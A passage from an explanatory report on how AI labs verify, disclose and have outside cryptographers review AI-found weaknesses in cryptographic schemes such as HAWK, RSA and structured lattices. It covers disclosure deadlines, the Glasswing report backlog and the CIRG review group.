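**Has anyone checked the result?** Attacks that run on an ordinary computer are easy to check. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key for 13-round LEA, run the attack, and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to check the argument by reading it. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers who weren't experts in cryptography needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the HAWK and AES results as very different in quality, though the same model produced both.

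The most dangerous attacks are therefore usually the quickest to confirm. If a lab says it needs many months to verify an attack, the attack probably takes too much computation to run, so it is unlikely to be an immediate threat. However, someone may find a way to run it with less computation before the lab finishes verifying it.

Applying the same questions to the findings that prompted the December warning shows how much the public knows about them. Some of the answers come from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose comments appear in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

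| Question | Public answer for the December findings |
|---|---|
| Is the scheme deployed? | Yes; Whitehouse's agency says they concern algorithms currently in use |
| Does the result hold at real key sizes? | Not disclosed |
| What does the attack cost? | Not disclosed, though the companies and Whitehouse see no immediate threat |
| Is a replacement ready? | Yes, the post-quantum standards |
| Can an attacker read past traffic? | Not disclosed |
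| Has anyone checked the result? | Whitehouse calls the discovery "new" and "valid" |

The companies have so far withheld the information an organisation would need to decide how quickly to act. Whitehouse's remark is the best public evidence that the findings are correct, but the NSA had briefed his agency, and he did not say whether his agency's own experts had checked the mathematics.

### Mosca's inequality

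The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a test of whether a migration will finish in time. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, migration will take y years, and an attacker will be able to use a break in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 years, and the attack becomes usable in 8. The last record sent under the old scheme, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15 (5 + 10), but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it from year 8, which is 7 years too early.

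| Situation | Secrecy needed (x) | Migration time (y) | Attack usable in (z) | x + y − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| The same, with faster migration | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| The same, with instant migration | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Hospital records, with the attack arriving early | 10 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Signatures, with the attack arriving early | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Even if the hospital migrated instantly, a record sent today would be exposed for 2 years, because it must stay secret until year 10 and the attack arrives in year 8. To be safe, the hospital would have had to finish migrating 2 years ago. Signatures protect no secrets, so their x is zero, and the organisation in the original example has 3 years to spare. If the attack arrives in year 3 instead, forgers can exploit the old scheme for 2 years while devices still trust it.

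Organisations can estimate x and y reasonably well, but z is mostly guesswork. Researchers have, however, published estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimate for breaking 2,048-bit RSA has fallen from tens of millions of physical qubits (the basic components of a quantum computer) several years ago to 10,000 in the latest work. The drop suggests that plans based on the older figures allow too much time, although it doesn't show when such a machine will exist.

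There is no comparable public estimate for a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers, and what a lab does after finding one also affects z. If a practical method leaks, z falls to zero for whoever obtains it.

### Two common grading errors

People often mistake a large computation for a mathematical discovery. RSA-260, a 260-digit number long used as a public challenge, was factored in September 2026 with known methods and more computing power. The same month, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the engineer coordinated computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm. Records like these show how much computing a known method needs to factor a number of a given size, but they don't make larger numbers any easier to factor.

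The names of the numbers are also confusing, because the 260 in RSA-260 is its length in decimal digits, while the 896 in RSA-896 and the 2048 in RSA-2048 are lengths in bits. RSA-260 is 862 bits long. By the usual rough formula for the best published factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 30 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

By late November, people were nevertheless claiming that someone had broken RSA-2048. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was "intensively reviewing" these claims. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) turned this into a warning from the agency that RSA "may have been cracked", although reviewing the claims did not mean the agency endorsed them. Faisal reported that, according to most experts, the number actually factored was RSA-896.

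Another common error is to apply a result for one key size to others. In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. One makes signatures easier to forge, and the other makes keys easier to factor. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes keys of that size as legacy and reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Summarizing the story as "AI found weaknesses in RSA" leaves out the key size, which is its most important fact.

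The size of the improvement also matters. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (roughly "Four billion queries for one forgery: AI tested the limits of RSA"), puts the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5, which is less than two bits of security. Even if the same reduction applied to 2,048-bit keys, it would lower their security only from about 112 bits to about 110. The four billion queries in the headline are also a serious obstacle. If each query goes to a device that holds the key and answers a thousand requests a second, one forgery takes 46 days of uninterrupted access.

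DeepMind's result also matters even though the keys are old. By the same rough formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so a well-funded attacker could probably have afforded it even before DeepMind's agents made it cheaper. Anyone whose device still relies on such a key should replace the key now.

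## Notifying designers and vendors

Once a lab has judged how serious a weakness is, it has to decide whom to tell first. The software industry usually follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Anthropic did this in 2026 for HAWK, the proposed signature scheme that its model had weakened, and it went smoothly. This would work much less well for RSA or P-256, because no single organisation can fix them.

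### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the product), usually with a way to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and writes a patch. Both sides keep the flaw secret, under what is called an embargo, until the vendor releases the patch with a public advisory. The finder publishes the technical details, often a few weeks later, to give users time to install the patch.

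Most disclosure rules deal with vendors who stall. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories, but it sets no deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between finders and vendors, and wrote a widely used guide to disclosure. By default, it publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

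Anthropic and OpenAI have policies for disclosing flaws that their models find. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for anything reported before 1 January 2027 and a much shorter one after that. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline.

| Policy | Publication if no patch arrives | Wait after a patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
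|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None fixed | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Usually 30 days for full details | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | None fixed | May publish |

Anthropic may extend a vendor's deadline by 14 days if the vendor is making progress. If a vendor hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline expires. OpenAI keeps its reports private and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It lists exceptions, including cases where the vendor cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, and a broad exception for protecting the public interest. Outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether Anthropic has met its deadlines, but OpenAI has not set any.

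Neither lab's policy mentions flaws in a mathematical scheme. Anthropic's policy covers open-source software and any closed-source software the company has permission to test. OpenAI's covers third-party software. The general rules also assume a product with a vendor, although the CERT/CC guide discusses flaws that many vendors share.

A lab could stretch some of these clauses to fit a broken scheme. If a flaw reflects an "ecosystem-wide pattern", Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and support every maintainer before the finding becomes public. It can also move its deadlines when a fix is exceptionally complex. OpenAI can share a report with national cybersecurity bodies instead of the vendor. But these clauses give almost no guidance on who counts as affected when much of the internet uses a scheme, or whether an extension can last four years.

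### HAWK

HAWK's designers were easy to notify because they were a small group, with ten authors named in the specification, and they wanted people to attack the scheme. They had submitted it to NIST, which publishes candidate schemes so that cryptographers can look for flaws before anyone relies on them. NIST advanced HAWK to the third round on 14 May 2026. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Preuß Mattsson, 2026) quotes a statement that HAWK's main challenge would be gaining a better understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

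Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. It also gave advance copies to the US government and to industry partners it did not name. On 28 July it announced the result on NIST's public mailing list and released the full paper with demonstration code. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that summarised the list discussion, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement.

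The process took longer than those 17 hours suggest. Even if Anthropic sent its report on the last day of June, the designers had four weeks to check the mathematics and decide what to do before the findings became public.

The attack also did less damage than the withdrawal suggests. When Anthropic said the attack halved HAWK's strength, it meant that a key would have to be twice as long to give the security originally promised. According to Qtonic Quantum, the attack reduced the estimated work to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. At a billion billion operations a second, 2^108 operations would still take about 10 million years. The researchers recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server, but that version existed only as a target for cryptanalysts.

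HAWK was withdrawn because it was no longer competitive. Its appeal was its small, fast signatures, and doubling the parameters would have removed most of that advantage. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was "not completely broken" and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough. He adds that the team knew it was taking a risk by pushing the design towards maximum efficiency.

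Full publication did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no signatures to forge or customers to warn. It also let outsiders check the argument and run the code, and it let designers of similar schemes see which kind of structure to avoid.

The embargo's benefit is less obvious, since there was nobody to protect. I think it mainly helped accuracy, by giving the people who knew HAWK best time to look for a mistake before Anthropic made a public claim about their work. This mattered because a different attack on HAWK had just turned out to be wrong. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a paper of 25 June that conjectured a far faster attack, based on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, tested the attack with the help of AI models and reported on 5 July that it did not run as fast as conjectured, because one of the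 assumptions appeared to fail. The Anthropic paper (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves its central step without such assumptions.

The embargo also had a small drawback. In July, researchers were still studying a scheme that its designers already knew had a serious problem. That is tolerable for a few weeks, but an embargo of several years would waste a lot of work and might lead companies to adopt a scheme that its own designers no longer trusted.

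An embargo on HAWK could not have lasted several years. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher had used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to find a weaker attack by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer whose earlier work came close to the Anthropic attack, thinks that only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, though the attack may already have been public by then, and knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find. When several groups are working on the same scheme, a lab should assume that any weakness it finds will stay secret for months at most.

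### Why the procedure fails for deployed schemes

Some cryptographic flaws fit the ordinary procedure because they are in the code and the mathematics is sound. Anthropic (2026) lists one in wolfSSL, a library that many devices use for secure connections. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates for any website, which is about as bad as a signature flaw can get, but wolfSSL has a maintainer who can correct the code and release a new version.

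If the flaw were in the elliptic-curve mathematics itself, the forgery would work against wolfSSL and every other library that used the same curve, even if their code were perfect.

No single vendor can fix every product that uses a weak algorithm. The inventors of RSA do not control the products that use it. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it can't update a bank's servers or a car's electronics. A lab would have to contact browser makers, cloud companies, library maintainers, certificate authorities (the companies that vouch for websites' public keys), chip makers and many others. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred.

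A broken scheme can't be patched, so everyone who uses it has to replace it. Birch cites NIST's view that replacing broken algorithms has taken a generation in the past. Even in the current migration, the most important US federal systems have until the end of 2030 to replace their key exchange.

Software disclosure deadlines are too short for this timescale. If Anthropic treated a break of a deployed scheme as a critical software flaw and reported it on 1 January 2027, the default publication date would be 31 January, almost four years before that federal deadline. The 30-day wait after a patch would not help, because there would be no single patch to count from.

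A new key exchange does not protect connections that someone has already recorded, so even a perfectly kept embargo protects only future traffic. The embargo can also do harm if organisations that don't know about the weakness keep sending long-lived secrets under the broken scheme.

Private notice can still do some good. A handful of companies run the main browsers and much of the world's cloud infrastructure, so if a lab told them first, they could begin replacing the scheme and protect a large share of connections without waiting for everyone else. Meanwhile, a small hospital or a foreign government would remain exposed without knowing it. Early notice is reasonable if it comes weeks before public disclosure and the companies use the time to prepare updates for everyone, but a gap of years is much harder to defend.

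### Earlier cases found by humans

In the MD5 case, the researchers deliberately avoided notifying some of the companies that could have fixed the problem. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures are applied to the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one. Cryptographers had published MD5 collisions (different files with the same fingerprint) in 2004, but some certificate authorities were still using MD5 four years later.

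In December 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues announced that they had used an MD5 collision to create a fake certificate authority that browsers would trust. They had warned Microsoft and Mozilla in advance, under non-disclosure agreements, because they feared that a certificate authority might go to court to stop their talk. They backdated the fake certificate so that it had already expired, and withheld details of their improved method. Four years of published warnings had not ended the use of MD5, but VeriSign, which owned the certificate brand they had exploited, stopped using it for that brand's new certificates within hours of the announcement.

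ROCA (2017) looked more like a normal software flaw. Researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys that were far too easy to factor. RSA itself was sound, and the researchers had one vendor to notify. They told Infineon in February, announced the flaw in October and published the full method about two weeks later.

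The repair was disruptive even with one vendor and eight months' notice. The faulty library was in smart cards and security chips around the world, including about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia had to suspend the affected certificates in November. The last two weeks of secrecy also achieved little, because the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed the attack from the limited information in the October announcement before the paper came out.

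In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, published two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, the successor to MD5. They applied a software disclosure deadline to a mathematical scheme, saying they would wait 90 days before releasing the code for making such files, in line with Google's policy. Even without the code, the two files caused trouble almost at once. Someone added them to the source code repository of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, and the repository stopped working properly.

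Ninety days was far too short for everyone to replace SHA-1. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, still used SHA-1 by default years later. The collision did limited damage mainly because cryptographers had published a theoretical attack in 2005 and browser makers were already phasing out SHA-1 certificates.

SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange, is the closest parallel to HAWK. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published their attack without an embargo at the end of July 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced the scheme to another round. The attack was much worse than the one on HAWK. It recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and SIKE's designers soon accepted that the scheme was insecure. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they used it alongside an elliptic-curve key exchange, so breaking SIKE alone did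 not expose that traffic.

HAWK's designers had at least four weeks' notice and SIKE's had none, yet both schemes left the competition without any known harm to users. Notifying the designers of an undeployed scheme early is courteous and helps to catch mistakes, but it makes little difference to public safety.

None of these cases tells us how to handle a sudden, practical break of a scheme that most of the internet uses. ROCA affected one company's products. MD5 and SHA-1 were widely deployed, but practical attacks came after 4 and 12 years of public warnings, and anyone who had followed the research had time to move. A lab that found a practical attack on elliptic curves would be giving the first warning and the last one at the same time. (The threat from quantum computers has at least given people another reason to start moving.)

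### Too many reports

AI has also strained the ordinary procedure by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. The best public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

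The count of 217 fixed flaws is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the reported flaws, but the ledger marked only 217 of these as fixed. Some of the 4,866 have therefore almost certainly been patched.

The same problem affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, put the dashboard's September total at 421, so it rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the review's harshness.

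The backlog is still large by Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November, and maintainers had patched about 12% of them. Many more had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted more than 29,000 possible flaws in October and said people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic described human checking as the bottleneck.

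Sending reports without that checking leaves it to the maintainers. Poireault writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of products, have published 34 of the reports Anthropic sent them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

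On 26 October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. Finders now have to post them publicly, a change Cornelißen attributes to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This seems sensible for minor bugs, since private reports take more work to handle and secrecy protects little. But it shows that private disclosure depends on recipients having time to handle the reports.

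Waiting to report a flaw also has risks, because an attacker could find it independently in the meantime. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same problems while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue.

Anthropic's shorter deadlines will increase this tension. If maintainers don't speed up, many flaws will still be unpatched when a 30-day limit expires, and Anthropic will have to either publish them anyway or miss its own deadline. In June, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had already failed to publish the details of ten flaws that were past the 90-day deadline.

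A lab will find far fewer weaknesses in cryptographic schemes than bugs in software, but each one can take much longer to check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each of five models broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that Anthropic helped to build. Participants in the discussion of HAWK on NIST's mailing list argued that anyone announcing an AI-found attack should supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme. One warned that there would otherwise be more claims than cryptographers could ever agree on.

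## Having a finding reviewed by outside cryptographers

A lab can show a finding to outside cryptographers before publishing it. They can look for mistakes, estimate how much work an attack would take and tell the public how worried to be. People are also more likely to believe them than a company judging its own work. Anthropic tried this in November 2026 with its papers on lattices. The reviewers did useful work, but news of the papers got out before publication.

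### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG describes itself on its website as a group "aiming to review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances". It advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected and planning for cryptographic resilience. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* noted that the site did not mention AI when it first drew attention.

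The 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Fourteen list a US university as their affiliation. The others work in Switzerland, Germany, France and Singapore, or in industry. About a third are known mainly for work on lattices. They include Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, who helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, who helped lay the theoretical foundations of encryption based on structured lattices. Fewer members specialize in elliptic curves.

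Most people learned of CIRG from Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer and co-author of the company's HAWK paper, who posted a link to its website on Sunday 29 November. CIRG promised a "forthcoming statement" on the site but gave no subject or date, and many people took Weis's post as a hint that something had broken. Weis then wrote that CIRG was independent and "not an Anthropic group". He explained, "I like the group's goal and shared it" (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*).

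CIRG and Anthropic had been in contact for at least two weeks. In its first statement, CIRG wrote that Anthropic had shared its lattice results with "several of us" on 16 November. The fullest account of the group's origins comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, as reported in Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report, so some details may be wrong. By this account, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, started an initiative to coordinate AI labs, NIST and academics. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results.

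If Drake is right, academics founded the group, which supports Weis's claim that it is independent. But its first job was to review one company's work, and it published its verdict the same evening the company published the papers. CIRG has not said on its site or in its statement who funds it, if anyone does.

### What the lattice papers claim

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers and a version of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) quotes the accompanying notes, in which Anthropic credits the results to "an internal research Claude model" and calls the algorithms "not practical" for the versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in use.

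The main paper contains a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind those two standards. The other three papers concern unstructured lattices, which have no algebraic pattern for an attacker to exploit but make cryptography slower.

| Target | Attacks on ordinary computers | Attacks on quantum computers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Anthropic found no improvement | Much faster for very large keys, far slower than earlier methods at real key sizes |
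| Unstructured lattices | Anthropic found no improvement | Anthropic found no improvement |

The gap between theory and practice is so wide partly because of how the standards set their key sizes. A structured lattice of this type has a degree, n, the size of each structured component, and a rank, k, the number of components. The new method gains its advantage as n grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which makes the new method slower under CIRG's formula.

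For a fixed k, CIRG gives the running time as n^O(log n). Whether anyone can use the attack depends on the constant hidden by the O. In a simplified version where the attack takes n^(c·log₂ n) operations, setting n to 256 gives 2^(64c). That is 2^64 operations if c is 1, which is within reach of a large computer, and 2^1024 if c is 16, which no computer could ever perform. Both values of c fit n^O(log n), so somebody has to estimate the constant before anyone can say whether ML-KEM is in danger.

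### What the reviewers added

CIRG made that estimate, using AI models to improve the attack and calculate how many operations it would take. Under assumptions that favoured the attacker, it estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. In the simplified formula, c is therefore above 15, and it would have to fall to about 2 for the attack to take 2^128 operations.

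Drake says that Anthropic's estimate fell from about 2^10,000 operations to 2^1,000 in the run-up to publication, though CIRG treats 2^1,000 as far too low. If the estimate did fall by roughly that much, the exponent shrank about tenfold before most cryptographers had seen the result. Another eightfold cut would bring it to around 128. The first savings are usually the easiest, so the trend may not continue, but such a fall would help to explain why CIRG expects further improvements in the near future.

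CIRG still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so an organisation that delayed its migration over worries about ML-KEM would be keeping the weaker option. CIRG also advises organisations to use the highest security level each application can support.

CIRG also encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. It endorses them more warmly than Vought's June memorandum did, and its advice looks better now that there is some doubt about both the old schemes and the new ones. For key exchange, there will eventually be another option. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup standard.

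Anthropic and CIRG broadly agree about what the results mean for lattices in the long run. Anthropic now has less confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, though it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company calls the main result a "limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future. CIRG calls the findings on unstructured lattices "meaningful evidence" in favour of those lattices.

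Some of that evidence is Anthropic's report that it looked for better attacks and found none. Such a report is weak evidence unless outsiders know how hard the company looked, as the model's first run on AES showed. CIRG therefore urges labs to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. This may be the statement's most useful recommendation, because journals rarely publish failed attacks.

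In a footnote, CIRG mentions another reason for caution. Researchers had recently used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a long-held assumption about how slowly certain logic problems can be solved) to find slightly faster ways to attack structured lattices with *ordinary* computers. CIRG describes Anthropic's result as separate from these attacks. AI had therefore contributed to two theoretical setbacks for structured lattices in a short time.

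In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted an unreviewed paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a lattice problem close to those behind the new standards. Cryptographers spent eight days wondering whether the standards were still secure, until two readers independently found an error that Chen could not repair. Anthropic's Lean proofs make a mistake of this kind much less likely. But checking a proof doesn't show what resources an attack would require or how a bank should respond, and CIRG's two weeks with the drafts were valuable for those questions.

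### The leaks before publication

According to Drake, Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November. It moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving and then to the following Monday. If Anthropic had kept the original date, the papers would have come out on the day of Aaronson's "bombshells" post, before most of the rumours had spread.

By Sunday, people outside CIRG were discussing the papers in public. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed, and he posted a hash of the main paper's title. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, someone had recovered the title by 7:10 on Monday morning, about eleven hours before Anthropic published. Anyone can hash a guess at the title and check whether the result matches the posted hash, and a computer can quickly try every likely wording. Hoskinson had not added a long random string (called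 a "salt") to the title before hashing it, which would have prevented this.

Nadim Kobeissi, the creator of the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, also had a copy of the result before it was published. He wrote on Monday morning that it was "very significant" and that Claude seemed to have discovered all of it. Hunt (2026), in *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin*, reports that Kobeissi expected Anthropic to publish within 24 hours and said the result did not involve RSA.

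Accounts differ on who posted the hash. Mowshowitz and Aaronson name Hoskinson, whereas Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) describes Kobeissi posting one in reply to a sceptic who had mocked him. Mowshowitz and Raw Story link to the same post, by security researcher Michael Debono, as the one that revealed the title. Hoskinson and Kobeissi may both have posted hashes of the title.

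Neither Hoskinson nor Kobeissi is on CIRG's list of members, so knowledge of the papers had clearly spread beyond the group. Drake thinks the leaks were accidental. He blames them on having too many reviewers and on using Slack instead of an encrypted messenger such as Signal. A group of cryptographers should have known better, but their use of Slack doesn't explain what people chose to post on X.

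The leaks harmed no one's security, because the result was useless to an attacker. They also corrected some of the rumours, because the recovered title referred to quantum algorithms and lattices, which showed anyone who understood the terms that the result was not the rumoured fast factoring method. Anthropic could have corrected those rumours itself on Saturday by announcing that it would publish a theoretical lattice result on Monday and that the result threatened nothing in use.

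Reviewers could also have used the drafts to trade Anthropic's shares. Novaknown reports that the shares rose 15.86% on Monday, before the papers came out, amid the encryption rumours and a reported pre-announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks. Anyone with a draft knew that the result had no practical use, while other investors were still guessing. There is no public evidence that a reviewer traded on this knowledge, but CIRG has published no rule against it, and any group that reviews unpublished work by a listed company needs one.

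### The backlash

Many readers felt cheated after a weekend of talk about the end of encryption. The prediction market Polymarket posted that the internet had declared the breakthrough a "nothingburger". Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, agreed that the danger had been greatly exaggerated, and cited an anonymous source in The Wall Street Journal who thought the quantum computers required might be impossible to build. Novaknown criticized the press more harshly for headlines that presented a result Anthropic itself called impractical as a crack in encryption. The Guardian, for example, reported that Anthropic said it had "cracked" a form of advanced data protection.

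Anthropic had not said that. It denied, in bold type, any practical consequences for today's security systems. Critics have a better case against the preceding days of hints from people who knew something but would not say what it was.

The cryptographers replied to the critics that a theoretical result can matter a great deal to the people who choose standards. Peikert said on X that the new method affected only lattices with a certain algebraic structure, but also called the situation "uncomfortable, largely new territory for cryptography". The same structure is common in fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another CIRG member, wrote before the papers came out that cryptographers had often chosen efficiency over cautious assumptions. He wanted them to "have Plan B and Plan C ready before Plan A breaks".

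This reply is convincing. Governments expect to rely on ML-KEM and ML-DSA for decades, and an early warning gives standards bodies time to prepare alternatives. But people worried about their bank accounts had no reason to pay attention to the result, as anyone who had read CIRG's statement would have known.

Presenting a theoretical result through an "incident review group" is risky, because people who felt misled in November may ignore the group when it reports a real incident. But CIRG's first public act was to say calmly that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the standards, and playing down a harmless result may make the group easier to believe when it raises an alarm.

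### OpenAI's October release

A group of outside mathematicians advised OpenAI on its release of 722 AI-written manuscripts in October. Their task was very different from that of CIRG, whose members could concentrate on one important result and a few related ones. No advisory group could have checked 722 papers line by line in a reasonable time, so the mathematicians' advice cannot have guaranteed that each paper was correct.

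Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day over a sign error. About 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. The checker had confirmed that those proofs were valid, but they proved different theorems.

Cryptographers who review AI-written attacks will have to watch for the same mistake. A Lean proof might show that an attack works on a scheme with one setting changed, and only someone who knows the real scheme would notice. Reviewers also have to recognise old results. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers.

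An error in a mathematics paper mostly embarrasses its publisher, and OpenAI could withdraw the three papers with little harm. A false report that a cryptographic scheme is broken could lead banks and hospitals to spend money replacing something that works. Wrongly declaring a scheme safe would be worse, because they might keep using one that attackers can break. It therefore makes sense for a few specialists to spend weeks on each important cryptographic finding, as CIRG did, even though this would be far too slow for hundreds of papers.

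OpenAI's release also contained no cryptanalysis. Whatever the mathematicians advised, their experience is weak evidence of how a lab and its reviewers would handle a result that might be dangerous to publish.

### Choosing reviewers, and letting them disagree

Neither Anthropic nor CIRG has explained how the people who saw the lattice drafts were chosen. Drake's account suggests that the academics' meeting at MIT largely determined the choice, but Anthropic still decided who received the package. A lab that picks its own reviewers can pick sympathetic ones, or just people it already knows.

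The lattice specialists had interests in the subject. Lyubashevsky was reviewing an attack on standards he helped design, and Peikert one on a field he helped create. Vaikuntanathan lists an affiliation with Duality Technologies, which sells products based on homomorphic encryption. None of this is improper, since the people best able to judge an attack on structured lattices are mostly those who have spent years building things with them, and nothing in CIRG's verdict looks softened. Anthropic's papers are also public, so anyone who suspects bias can redo the cost estimate. If a finding were unpublished, outsiders would have to take the reviewers' word, and a list of their interests would be much more important.

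CIRG's membership also leaves out most of the people who would have to act on a serious break. No member lists NIST, a browser maker or a certificate authority as an affiliation. The only member based in Asia is at the National University of Singapore, and there are none from Africa or Latin America. These gaps hardly matter for a theoretical result, but for a practical one the group would need people who know how quickly a browser or a payment network can change its cryptography, as well as people who can check the mathematics.

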